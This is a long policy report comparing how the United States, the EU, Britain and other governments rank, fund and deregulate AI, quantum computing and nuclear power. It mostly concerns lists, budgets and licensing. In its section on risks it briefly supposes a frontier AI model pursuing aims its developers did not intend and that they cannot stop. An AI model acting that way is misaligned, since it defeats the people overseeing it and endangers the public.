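# Governing AI, Quantum and Nuclear Technology as Critical and Emerging Technologies: Priorities, Deregulation and Safety

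## The three technologies and what "critical and emerging" means

On 26 March 2025 President Donald Trump wrote to Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate had just confirmed as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In his *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (2025) Trump asked how the United States could secure its position as "the unrivaled world leader in critical and emerging technologies", and he gave three examples: artificial intelligence (AI), quantum information science and nuclear technology. Governments call a technology "critical and emerging" when it matters to national security or economic strength and is still developing fast. To secure US leadership, Trump wanted faster research, stronger supply chains, more private investment and help for American companies abroad, and he wanted the country to "dismantle regulatory barriers".

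He did not say which barriers he meant or which of the three technologies they were holding back. The omission matters because American rules treated the three very differently in early 2025. Running a commercial power reactor required a federal license, but building a quantum computer or training an AI model required no license.

Trump compared his letter to one that Franklin Roosevelt sent in 1944 to his science adviser, Vannevar Bush. Roosevelt asked about publishing wartime research, fighting disease, public support for science and finding young talent, but not about regulation. Deregulation was already a theme in Trump's first term. When the White House announced its first national strategy on critical and emerging technologies in October 2020, it took credit for "removing regulatory barriers to innovation". Kratsios had also grouped the three technologies together before the letter,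 in written testimony for his confirmation hearing. He told senators that the future global order depended on who led in "AI, quantum, nuclear, and other critical and emerging technologies", according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

Industry read the letter as leaving room for some rules. Nextgov's *Trump calls on OSTP to 'blaze a trail' in global tech dominance* (2025) quotes Aaron Cooper of the software trade group BSA, who welcomed lower barriers and, in the same statement, asked for "clear and consistent expectations" for AI developers.

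### What the technologies do, and what could go wrong

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms in a steady chain reaction, and the heat makes steam that turns a turbine. Utilities have sold electricity from reactors since the 1950s. In early 2025 the United States had 94 reactors, which supplied a little under a fifth of its electricity. Most builders are large, long-established companies (Westinghouse, Russia's Rosatom, France's EDF, the Chinese state companies), though start-ups with smaller designs have joined them. Fusion, which joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, is much less mature, and no fusion plant sells electricity. The US Department of Energy plans to scale up the private fusion industry by the mid-2030s, according to Nuclear News' *DOE's latest fusion strategy aims for commercial energy by the 2030s* (2026).

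A fission reactor is dangerous because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and if the containment also fails, radioactive material escapes. This happened at Chernobyl in 1986, after which the authorities moved more than 300,000 people, and at Fukushima in 2011, when more than 150,000 people left their homes. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear safety, must approve a commercial reactor before anyone builds or runs it.

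Quantum information science uses quantum physics to compute, measure and communicate. Measurement is the oldest of these uses. Atomic clocks are quantum devices, and navigation satellites have carried them for decades. Quantum communication encodes information in single particles of light, so an eavesdropper leaves traces. A few governments and telecoms companies already run such networks. Quantum computing is the least mature of the three and gets most of the political attention.

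An ordinary computer works on bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and it takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe the joint state of *n* qubits. But reading out the result gives only one ordinary answer, so a useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out and leave the right one. People know how to do this for only some problems. One is factoring very large numbers, for which the mathematician Peter Shor published a method in 1994. Much of the encryption that protects banking, government and the web depends on this problem, or a closely related one, being too hard to solve.

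Shor's method needs a far better quantum computer than anyone had in early 2025. Qubits are error-prone, so it takes many physical qubits to make one reliable one. The largest machines then had around a thousand physical qubits, while a widely cited 2019 estimate put the number needed to break a standard encryption key at 20 million (later estimates are much lower). Those building quantum computers include IBM, Google, smaller firms such as IonQ and Quantinuum, and state-backed laboratories in China.

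The worst plausible harm is that somebody finishes such a machine and uses it to read other people's secrets, including traffic they recorded years earlier. A country that loses the race can still protect itself with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is designed to withstand quantum attack. The US government published its first standards for it in August 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, therefore overstated the danger in its 2025 report when it predicted that the leader in quantum technology and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). In early 2025 quantum computing had no safety regulator, and most of the law that applied to it was a set of Commerce Department restrictions on some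 exports.

AI is a broad term that includes older technology, such as the software that reads addresses on envelopes. Governments are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains a very large neural network to predict text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build these models in the United States, and developers in China include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The products already have a mass market, but the underlying technology still changes from month to month.

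In the worst plausible cases, a model helps someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or it pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Experts disagree widely about how likely these cases are. In early 2025, developers did not need approval from any US authority to release a frontier model. On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The remaining federal oversight consisted of voluntary testing at a Commerce Department institute and the ordinary powers of sector regulators, such as the drug regulator's authority over AI in medical devices.

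The three technologies differ in whom they could harm and how well the risk can be estimated. A reactor accident most endangers people who live near the plant, although fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. American regulators plan for these people with a zone of about ten miles around a large reactor. The evidence on radiation's effects is also good, because researchers have followed exposed populations since the 1940s. A quantum computer threatens anyone in the world who still relies on older encryption, but those people can mostly remove the threat themselves by changing their software in time. Harm from frontier AI isn't confined to one place either, and there is no good record of past accidents from which to estimate the chance of a severe one. A developer can copy a model and its flaws to millions of users in a day, and cannot recall the model once it has published the weights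 (the numbers that make up the trained network). Because the risk is so poorly measured, severe harms could also turn out to be rarer than people fear.

### What the federal definition requires

In ordinary English, "critical" means that the stakes are high and "emerging" means that the technology is immature. A technology can be critical without being emerging, like an old water-treatment plant, or emerging without being critical, like a new kind of games console that has no bearing on anyone's security.

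The official definition hardly requires a technology to be emerging. The White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020) covers technologies that the National Security Council, the president's security staff, has assessed "to be critical, or to potentially become critical" to the country's military, intelligence or economic advantage. This is partly circular, because a technology is critical if the council judges it so. The definition also sets no age limit. Only the words "potentially become" suggest immaturity, and a technology already judged critical qualifies without them.

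Later versions changed the wording more than the logic. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022) covered advanced technologies "potentially significant to U.S. national security", and the *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) kept that phrase. The latest list, an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026), sets a higher threshold. It covers technologies that "are or may become critically important", and stresses that this is narrower than everything relevant to security, or even important to it. All four versions refer to "advantage", "security" or "leadership", but none gives potential harm to the public as a reason for including a technology.

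The lists themselves have moved around more than the definition.

| List | Number of areas | AI | Quantum | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | Own heading | Own heading | No heading; at most part of "Energy Technologies" |
| February 2022 | 19 | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading, "Advanced Nuclear Energy Technologies" |
| February 2024 | 18 | Own heading | Own heading | Two lines under "Clean Energy Generation and Storage" |
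| August 2026 | 14 | Own heading, merged with autonomy | Own heading | Own heading, "Nuclear energy" |

AI and quantum have had their own headings throughout. Nuclear energy began without a heading, then got its own, was moved into clean energy, and was separated again, all within six years, because the politics of energy changed. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*, which compares the last two lists, notes that the 2026 list replaced the clean-energy category with a nuclear-only one and dropped batteries and grid integration. ExchangeMonitor's *White House links nuclear energy to national security and deterrence* (2026) reported that the new strategy "elevates" nuclear energy to a critical technology, which is true only in comparison with 2024. Tom's Hardware also counts post-quantum cryptography as a new entry in 2026, but it was listed under quantum in 2022,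 disappeared in 2024, and is now under cybersecurity.

Agencies negotiate the lists, which helps explain why they change. In 2020 departments told the National Security Council's staff what mattered to their own missions, and the staff arranged the results in alphabetical order. For the 2022 and 2024 editions, experts from 18 departments and offices worked towards a consensus. The 2020 strategy divided technologies into three groups, but its drafters never said which technologies belonged in each. Under the strategy, the United States had to lead in the first group, could be a peer among allies in the second, and should only manage the risks of the third, which included research too new for anyone to know its implications.

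The White House's 2026 strategy comes closer to distinguishing "critical" from "emerging". It lists 12 "key enabling technologies" for military advantage, including AI and nuclear energy but not quantum. It also names three "potentially transformative emerging technologies" whose implications are still uncertain: AI, biotechnology and quantum. The strategy therefore treats AI as both important now and unsettled, nuclear energy only as important now, and quantum mainly as a technology that may matter later. In an appendix that matches 14 areas to security needs, quantum is likewise the only area with marks in parentheses, which indicate that the specific implications "have yet to emerge".

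### What a place on the list does

Listing a technology has no direct legal force. LexBlog wrote of an earlier edition that inclusion does not automatically bring strict export controls, though it may foreshadow them. Most of the effect comes from officials consulting the list when they use their existing powers.

The 2026 edition differs most from its predecessors on funding. The 2022 and 2024 editions included a warning not to read the list as "a priority list for either policy development or funding". Ambrose (2024), in *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies*, pointed out that the White House normally sets research priorities in a separate annual budget memorandum. The 2026 appendix has no such warning. Instead, the White House tells agencies to keep "a dedicated focus" on American leadership in every listed area and to favor those areas in public-private partnerships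 for early and middle-stage development, with AI, quantum and nuclear all named. It also wants scholarships in the listed fields. Under Biden, according to Ambrose, an executive order on AI used the list to determine which foreign experts should get easier visas.

Research security means protecting publicly funded science from theft and covert foreign influence. The 2026 strategy calls for automated vetting of grant proposals, better tracking of who ends up with federal money, and a ban on funding fundamental research at high-risk entities, such as firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. An FBI-led counterintelligence team gives special attention to quantum researchers. A university laboratory working in a listed field may therefore get more money but also more paperwork.

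Investment screening has its own legal definition of "critical technologies," separate from the White House list. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Some foreign investments in companies that make critical technologies require a filing with CFIUS before the deal closes, as the law firm Linklaters explains. The federal regulation defining the term, eCFR's *Critical technologies*, gives six categories, nearly all taken from existing control lists. The first five are weapons, certain goods with both civil and military uses, nuclear equipment and technology, nuclear facilities and materials, and dangerous germs and toxins. The sixth is "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department has put under export control. The White House list may still influence how reviewers think,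 because some of the offices that helped write it probably also sit in the committee's weekly meetings, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

Export controls, the rules on which technology may go to which foreign countries or persons, use the two words in an unusual way. A 2018 provision of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires officials to identify technologies that are essential to national security and are not already in the first five of those six categories. An "emerging" technology therefore becomes "critical" only when the Commerce Department puts a control on it. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, and did not explain how to tell them apart.

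The results have been modest. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), publishes a table of the controls it has adopted under this provision on the page of BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*. It has 46 that other countries agreed to, and 28 of those are precursor chemicals and marine toxins. One covers post-quantum encryption algorithms. The only control that BIS adopted alone was on software for training neural networks to analyze images of terrain, and it expired in January 2023 after other governments declined to join. Neither frontier models nor quantum computers are in the table, although the department restricted exports of some quantum computers by a separate rule in 2024. (The same page reprints the 2026 list with "Super intelligence (SI)" where the White House had written AI.)

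According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), Treasury rules in force since January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies and require investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress extended the restrictions to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, and to five more countries. Of the three technologies in Trump's letter, the restrictions name AI and quantum but not nuclear technology, which much older controls on nuclear exports and assistance already cover.

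### Three hard cases

A conventional reactor is critical by any definition. It supplies power that cities depend on, and a foreign buyer of a company that makes specialized reactor parts would be subject to the investment rules, however old the design. It is not emerging, since the first American commercial plant started up in 1957. The 2022 and 2024 lists could include it under "nuclear energy systems". In 2026 the White House wrote "advanced fission reactors" instead, which seems to exclude the older type, but it also said that such entries only illustrate the scope of an area. In his letter, Trump uses the term "nuclear technology" without any limit. An official who wanted to relax rules for old reactors in the name of emerging technology could find more support in the letter than in the list.

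The small modular reactor is harder to classify. The term usually means a reactor of up to about 300 megawatts, perhaps a third of a conventional unit, which the maker builds largely in a factory and ships to the site. Small reactors are old, and one first drove a submarine in January 1955. Several of the unconventional coolants are old too, and an experimental American reactor cooled by liquid metal made electricity in 1951. Nobody has yet shown that a factory can produce such reactors in numbers and at a competitive price. In early 2025 Russia and China each had one small plant selling power, and the United States had none. The small modular reactor is therefore emerging more because it is unproven as a product than because its physics is new. How much regulators know about its hazards depends on the design, because decades of evidence from large water-cooled plants apply fairly well to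 a small water-cooled reactor but much less well to one that dissolves its fuel in molten salt.

AI fits the label awkwardly for another reason, which is that it is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a reactor. Of the 13 other areas on the 2026 list, four mention AI by name: materials, computing, cybersecurity and semiconductors. People use it in most of the rest. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, an AI program that Trump set up in November 2025, is meant to link computers, laboratories and data "across every major scientific domain" (quoted in Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). The AI entry ranges from drone swarms to "interpretability and control", which is research into understanding and restraining AI systems, so it includes both a source of danger and some of the work on reducing it.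 A reactor's license can cover its owner, site and purpose, but an official overseeing AI must first decide whether to watch the model, the company that trained it, or how others later use it.

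## How the United States ranks the three

In his letter, Trump named AI first, quantum information science second and nuclear technology third, and American officials have mostly kept to that order since. Listing a technology first requires no further action, but a government can also give it priority by spending public money on it, sparing it when other research loses funding, setting a national goal with a deadline, or relaxing the rules that apply to it. In early December 2026, these five kinds of priority gave different rankings.

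| Kind of priority | AI | Quantum | Nuclear (civil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in official texts | 1st | 2nd | 3rd, often filed under energy |
| Public money for research | 1st, narrowly (about $2.8 billion) | 3rd (about $1 billion) | 2nd (about $2.6 billion) |
| Protection from cuts | 1st | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd |
| Dated national goals | 2nd (double research productivity within a decade) | 3rd (a computer for science, with no date in the research memo) | 1st (ten large reactors under construction by 2030, a fusion demonstration by the mid-2030s) |
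| Rules relaxed | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

These rankings are judgments, and some are close. Still, nuclear technology ranks last of the three in the texts but first for goals and relaxed rules. Quantum ranks second in the texts but last for money, goals and relaxed rules.

The bottom row partly reflects how many rules there were to relax. Trump overhauled reactor licensing by executive order in May 2025, but there were far fewer rules to remove for AI and almost none for quantum computing. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, his formal reply to Trump's letter, called the nuclear industry the most extreme case of overregulation. He also complained that talented builders drift into software, "where the regulatory burden is lightest". His examples of reforms to extend to other sectors concerned nuclear power, drugs and drones. Of the three technologies in the letter, then, the call to dismantle barriers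 applies mostly to nuclear power.

### The two research memoranda

The White House's annual memo on research priorities guides agencies as they draft their budget requests. Kratsios and Russell Vought, who runs the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, signed the memo for fiscal 2027. It is dated 23 September 2025, and the fiscal year began in October 2026. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) lists five priorities for agencies. The first is critical and emerging technologies, with AI ranked first and quantum second, followed by semiconductors, communications, computing and manufacturing.

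Nuclear energy came under the second priority, "American energy dominance", in a list that began with fossil fuels. Trump had named three critical and emerging technologies, but six months later only two were listed under "critical and emerging technologies". The guidance on nuclear energy was still fairly generous. Vought and Kratsios wanted agencies to support the demonstration of very small reactors, small modular reactors and designs with unconventional coolants, and to study the recycling of spent fuel. They expected private companies to pay for more of the later stages.

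The AI part of the 2027 memo included a good deal of safety research. It called for work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), on "controllability" and "steerability" (getting a model to do what its operators intend), and on resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. It also called for better ways to measure how reliable and accurate AI systems are. These were recommendations on what to request. *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027* (McKenzie, 2025) notes that Congress sets the research budget.

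The next memo, for fiscal 2028, appeared on 21 July 2026 as an annex to Kratsios's report. Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, organized much of it around national missions, on the model of the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings. There are six:

- AI: the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research.
- Quantum: a federal effort to build a quantum computer large enough to be useful to scientists.
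- Fusion: a demonstration of commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s.
- Space: a return to the Moon by 2028, a lunar base, and nuclear power for use in space.
- Robotics: general-purpose machines that can work reliably in the real world.
- Semiconductors: new ways to make and package chips.

Kratsios and Vought give fission a mission in space but not on Earth. Their memo mentions ordinary nuclear power as a beneficiary of research in physics, materials and manufacturing, and as a subject for scientific AI models, but they no longer ask for demonstrations of particular reactor types. This is probably because their view of what federal research money is for has changed. They told agencies to raise the share of foundational research, and to justify any large expansion of later-stage development by explaining why it wouldn't happen without federal support. Fission needs capital, customers and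 licenses more than it needs new physics. In his accompanying report, Kratsios blamed its long stagnation on regulatory choices that made building uneconomical. If he is right, a research mission would not help much.

Kratsios and Vought also dropped safety research from the 2028 memo, which does not list AI safety, interpretability, controllability or the evaluation of AI models as priorities. The closest items are reliable robots, secure data centers for sensitive research, and the mathematics of uncertainty. Everything under the AI heading concerns the use of AI in science: models trained for particular fields, better datasets, and laboratories that AI systems can run.

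Kratsios and Vought explained why they avoided much of AI research. They didn't want the Genesis Mission to end up "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", and they told agencies to prefer work that industry is unlikely to do by itself. This is sensible, since a federal grant would make little difference to the race to build a larger chatbot. But the same reasoning favors public money for at least some safety research. A company can charge for a more capable model, whereas much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who never paid for it. A company also cannot provide an independent check on its own products.

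The omission means agencies are no longer instructed to include safety research in their next budget, but it does not ban them from funding it. An agency could still justify the research as work that industry neglects, and could cite the August 2026 technology list, which also covers it. In May 2026, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) still listed security, resilience and evaluation among the aims of federal AI research.

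### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 through Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He put it under the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department must link these computers to federal data and robotic laboratories. The plan is for researchers to train a model on data from a field such as materials science, and for AI agents to use the model to propose a hypothesis and plan a test. A robotic laboratory would then run the test, and the result would guide the next hypothesis.

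The order gave the department 60 days to name at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. Trump listed six fields that the challenges should cover, including nuclear energy (fission and fusion) and quantum information science. In this program, therefore, AI is mainly a tool, and nuclear and quantum technology are among the fields to use it in. By the spring of 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 outside organizations, published 26 challenges and invited applications for funding, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

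The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This goal isn't in Trump's order. It comes from an Energy Department press release, which McKenzie (2025) reported the next day, and Kratsios and Vought later adopted it in their memo. None of these documents gives a way to measure it. The order does require a yearly report on "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but a count of publications would be a poor measure, since AI makes papers much easier to write. Kratsios himself warned that results have become far easier to produce but not to verify. In 2035, people could easily disagree about whether the country had met the goal, whereas the number of reactors under construction in 2030 will be easy to check.

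Funding is also uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI noted that an executive order can assign work but "cannot itself provide new funding or legal authority". (The institute also saw the mission as a chance to modernize oversight of research that people could misuse.) Before the order, Congress had given the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and the department's nuclear weapons agency $115 million to use AI in national security work. Most of the remaining funding depends on the annual budget.

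### Budgets and cuts

No official total covers all three technologies on the same terms, so the sums in the ranking table are only roughly comparable. For AI, the National Science and Technology Council reported that the president requested $2.8 billion for research across the government in fiscal 2026. For quantum research, OODA Loop's *National Quantum Initiative* reports over $1 billion in fiscal 2024 and 2025, or roughly that much a year. For nuclear energy, Congress gave the Energy Department $2.6 billion for fission and fusion in fiscal 2026.

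That last figure excludes weapons, and if they count as "nuclear technology", the comparison is no longer close. In the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026), the request for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads and naval reactors, is $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, 29 percent more than the year before.

The main civil items that Congress and the agencies report separately changed as follows between the 2026 law and the president's 2027 request.

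| Program | Enacted, fiscal 2026 | Requested, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, Office of Nuclear Energy | $1,785 million | $1,534 million |
| Energy Department, fusion research | $806 million | $755 million |
| Energy Department, new Office of AI and Quantum | None | $1,200 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI | $56 million | $73 million |
| NIST, quantum | $90 million | $62 million |

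The Energy Department figures come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The department's own brief lists $1,685 million for nuclear energy in 2026, which would make the proposed cut 9 percent instead of 14. Some of the reduction is only an accounting change, because the department moved nuclear waste research to a separate budget line, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*.

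AI does best in the request, but much of its gain comes from the new office. AI funding across the Energy Department would rise by 122 percent to $1.97 billion, including $1.2 billion for the office, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President's FY2027 Dept of Energy Budget Request*. Zhang (2026) explained in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the office would spend this on three AI supercomputers and some quantum work, using money that Congress had approved under Biden for hydrogen projects. In its own spending bill, the House reversed the president's order of priority between the new office and nuclear energy. It gave the office nothing and raised nuclear energy to $1.8 billion, slightly above the 2026 level.

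The request for safety work is about 2% of the sum for the new AI and quantum office. It would give $27 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models by agreement with their developers. This would more than double CAISI's budget and pay for more tests of what models can do and whether they threaten national security.

Priority fields have mostly received smaller cuts rather than full protection. The Energy Department's Office of Science would lose 13 percent overall, with cuts of 1 percent to computing research, 6 percent to fusion, and more than half to biological and environmental research. Within the fusion budget, funding for research would rise, and the largest reduction would be to the American contribution to ITER, the international fusion project in France. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much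 university research, would lose 55 percent of its budget. Its AI and quantum funding would also fall below the 2025 level, but the two fields would make up more than a fifth of the remaining budget.

This protection matters less if Congress refuses to make the cuts, as it did in 2026. According to MeriTalk, the administration had asked for a 56 percent cut to the NSF for that year, with exceptions for AI and quantum. Congress cut the agency by about 3 percent. In early December 2026, it had still not settled the 2027 budget, with a deadline on the 11th. Even when Congress approves money, an agency may not spend it. Scientific American reported that members of Congress asked Kratsios at a hearing about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, and he said he didn't know the details.

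The proposed cuts also fit poorly with Kratsios and Vought's argument that the government's advantage as a funder lies in basic research with distant benefits, especially in the physical sciences. The 2027 request would cut a fifth of the funding for the Energy Department program that studies materials and chemistry, on which both quantum devices and reactors rely. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *FY 2027 Proposed R&D Cuts* that private capital cannot replace this kind of research.

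The effect of federal spending also depends on how much private money a field already has. Stanford University counted about $109 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2024, nearly 40 times the federal request for AI research in 2026. That count leaves out what Google, Microsoft and other listed companies spend on their own data centers, and investment has grown greatly since. Quantum start-ups worldwide raised only about $2 billion in 2024, according to the consultancy McKinsey. The federal government is therefore a minor funder of AI and a major funder of quantum research, even though it spends more on AI. In *President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), the White House took credit for $625 million in support for national quantum research institutes. A sum that size can change the direction of quantum research, but could not do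 the same for AI.

### Lists for defense and national security

Defense officials rank the technologies differently from science officials, and not always consistently. In November 2025 the Pentagon reduced its critical technology areas from 14 to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (keeping forces supplied under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy (such as lasers), and scaled hypersonics. The names are in alphabetical order, so being on the list indicates priority but AI's first place does not. Nuclear energy is not on the list, although the Navy has used reactors for decades and the Army wants small ones for its bases.

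Nine months later, the White House made the opposite choice in its August 2026 strategy, which lists nuclear energy but not quantum among military technologies. The lists' different purposes may explain some of this. The Pentagon's six are areas where its research office wants quick results, while the White House was describing what military strength depends on. Still, an official could cite a recent document to rank either quantum or nuclear second to AI.

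The National Security Strategy, which the White House released in December 2025, is closer to the research memos. Its goal is for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It treats nuclear power as part of energy dominance, alongside oil, gas and coal, and lists an advantage in AI among the expected benefits of cheap energy.

### Nuclear power as an input to AI

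Officials often value nuclear power for what it can do for AI. Data centers that train and run large models need electricity day and night, and American reactors run at full power for more than 90 percent of the year. A large reactor produces about a gigawatt, roughly what the biggest AI sites need. In its 2027 budget, the Energy Department justified investment in nuclear and other reliable sources by "growing electricity demand driven by AI, data centers, and advanced manufacturing". Kratsios also cited the energy needs of AI and manufacturing as a reason for rewriting the nuclear rules. In one of his May 2025 orders, Trump told the department to begin designating some AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities. The equipment that powers them, including reactors, could then count as critical to defense too.

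Technology companies have made the same connection in their power purchases. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The owner closed the reactor in 2019 and now plans to restart it.

Timing weakens AI demand as a reason to build new reactors, though, because data centers need power now. The last two large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. If companies start ten more by 2030, most of the electricity will probably arrive in the second half of the 2030s. Increasing output at existing plants and reopening closed reactors would both be faster. Trump also asked for five extra gigawatts from existing plants, about as much as five new large reactors would supply, and a few closed reactors can reopen. But these options are limited, and neither requires anyone to develop an emerging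 technology.

Nuclear power is also replaceable as an input to AI, since most developers can use electricity whether it comes from uranium or natural gas. The Energy Department's proposed $3.5 billion program for constant power covers coal and gas plants, hydropower, geothermal energy and transmission lines as well as nuclear equipment. If gas plants prove quicker or cheaper, or if AI needs less power than expected, this argument for reactors weakens. Supporters of nuclear power have other arguments, such as exports and a secure fuel supply, but these long predate the AI boom and led to little construction.

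The link affects regulation as well as budgets. According to Kratsios, Trump directed the NRC to weigh nuclear energy's benefits to economic and national security in its decisions. If officials count AI leadership among those benefits, the NRC, a safety regulator, would also be considering the demand for computing power when it makes decisions about reactors.

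## How other governments rank the three

Governments outside the United States mostly put AI and quantum technology on their lists of critical technologies. They tend to cover nuclear energy in separate energy plans, sometimes with far more funding. The table applies the five kinds of priority used for the American ranking to five other governments and shows which technology comes first in each case.

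| Kind of priority | EU | UK | China | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in official texts | AI and quantum | AI and quantum | AI | AI | No single list |
| Public money | AI, in announced plans | Nuclear | Unclear | AI, counted with chips | Nuclear |
| Protection from cuts | No clear test | Nuclear | No clear test | No clear test | No clear test |
| Dated goals | AI | AI and quantum | AI | Nuclear | Nuclear |
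| Rules relaxed | AI, by delaying some duties | Nuclear | Unclear | Nuclear | Nuclear |

The entries in this table are judgments, as in the American table. The row on cuts is nearly empty because none of these governments has proposed research cuts on the scale of the American ones.

### The European Union

In October 2023 the European Commission asked member states to assess the risks of ten technology areas. Its *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) starts with advanced semiconductors and AI, followed by quantum technology and biotechnology. The Commission considered these four "highly likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks" of technology leaking abroad, and wanted a joint assessment of them by the end of that year. Nuclear energy is lower on the list, in the energy technologies group with hydrogen, solar panels and batteries.

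The Commission was ranking risks, so "highest priority" meant first to be assessed, not first to be funded. It said at the time that nobody could predict what measures would follow. Nuclear technology may rank low partly because older export controls already cover it. The Commission chose the ten areas based on how transformative each technology was, whether armed forces could use it, and whether people could use it to violate human rights. The American definitions don't include a human rights test.

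The European Commission published a proposed EU law dedicated to quantum technology on 25 November. It had planned to do so in the second quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Quantum Act*. The proposal aims to improve research, increase practical use, and secure systems and supplies, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*. Researchers would share facilities, small companies would get help finding public customers, and governments would coordinate their move to post-quantum cryptography. *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would also exclude companies controlled from outside the EU from public quantum contracts. The proposal is mainly an industrial policy. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must both still approve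 it.

Reports of the cost of the EU's proposed Quantum Act differ widely. Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) gives a large figure in its headline, but Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026) reports that the law would set no fixed budget and that funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget. The €50 billion is therefore probably a hope for total investment, much of it private. Past spending is a firmer guide. According to Design & Reuse's *Europe prepares its Quantum Act* (2025), the EU and its members committed more than €11 billion to quantum technology in the five years to 2025. The EU itself provided nearly €2 billion of that. National governments paid the other four-fifths or more, which is why the proposal emphasizes coordination.

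The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would try to mobilize €200 billion for AI, about a quarter of it from public funds. It has also proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI law. The EU wants 75 percent of companies to use AI, cloud computing or large-scale data analysis by 2030. Its goal of becoming a global leader in quantum technology by the same year is much harder to check.

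Nuclear energy gets more EU funding than its place on the 2023 list suggests. The EU set aside about €5.6 billion for the ITER fusion project from 2021 to 2027, or about €800 million a year, roughly twice its own annual spending on quantum technology. Fission is mostly a national matter, because member states choose their own energy sources and disagree sharply about nuclear power.

France shows how much national rankings can differ. The France report in the Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* lists €2.5 billion of public money for AI under the France 2030 investment plan and €1 billion over four years for quantum technology. The state-owned utility EDF plans six large reactors at an estimated cost of about €73 billion, and the government intends to cover at least half of the construction cost with a subsidized loan. Although the loan would have to be repaid, even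 a modest subsidy on a sum that size could exceed the budget of the whole quantum program.

### Britain and the Technology Prosperity Deal

The British government's Science and Technology Framework of March 2023 names five critical technologies: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. The industrial strategy of June 2025 kept all five, under slightly different names, and added cybersecurity. It put fission and fusion in a separate chapter on clean energy.

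The government's spending plans, published the same month, give a different order.

| Field | Public commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell C, a large nuclear plant | £14.2 billion | To 2030 |
| Small modular reactors | £2.5 billion | To 2030 |
| Fusion | £2.5 billion | Five years |
| AI action plan | £2 billion | To 2030 |
| Quantum strategy (2023) | £2.5 billion | Ten years |

The three nuclear lines add up to £19.2 billion, more than nine times the money for the AI plan. Most of it is for building Sizewell C, a power station that will use a decades-old French design. The government also owns a share of the plant and expects a return. Fusion is a fairer comparison because it is still mainly research and development. It gets about £500 million a year, roughly as much as the AI plan and twice as much as the quantum strategy. Nuclear energy is therefore well funded even without the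 construction costs.

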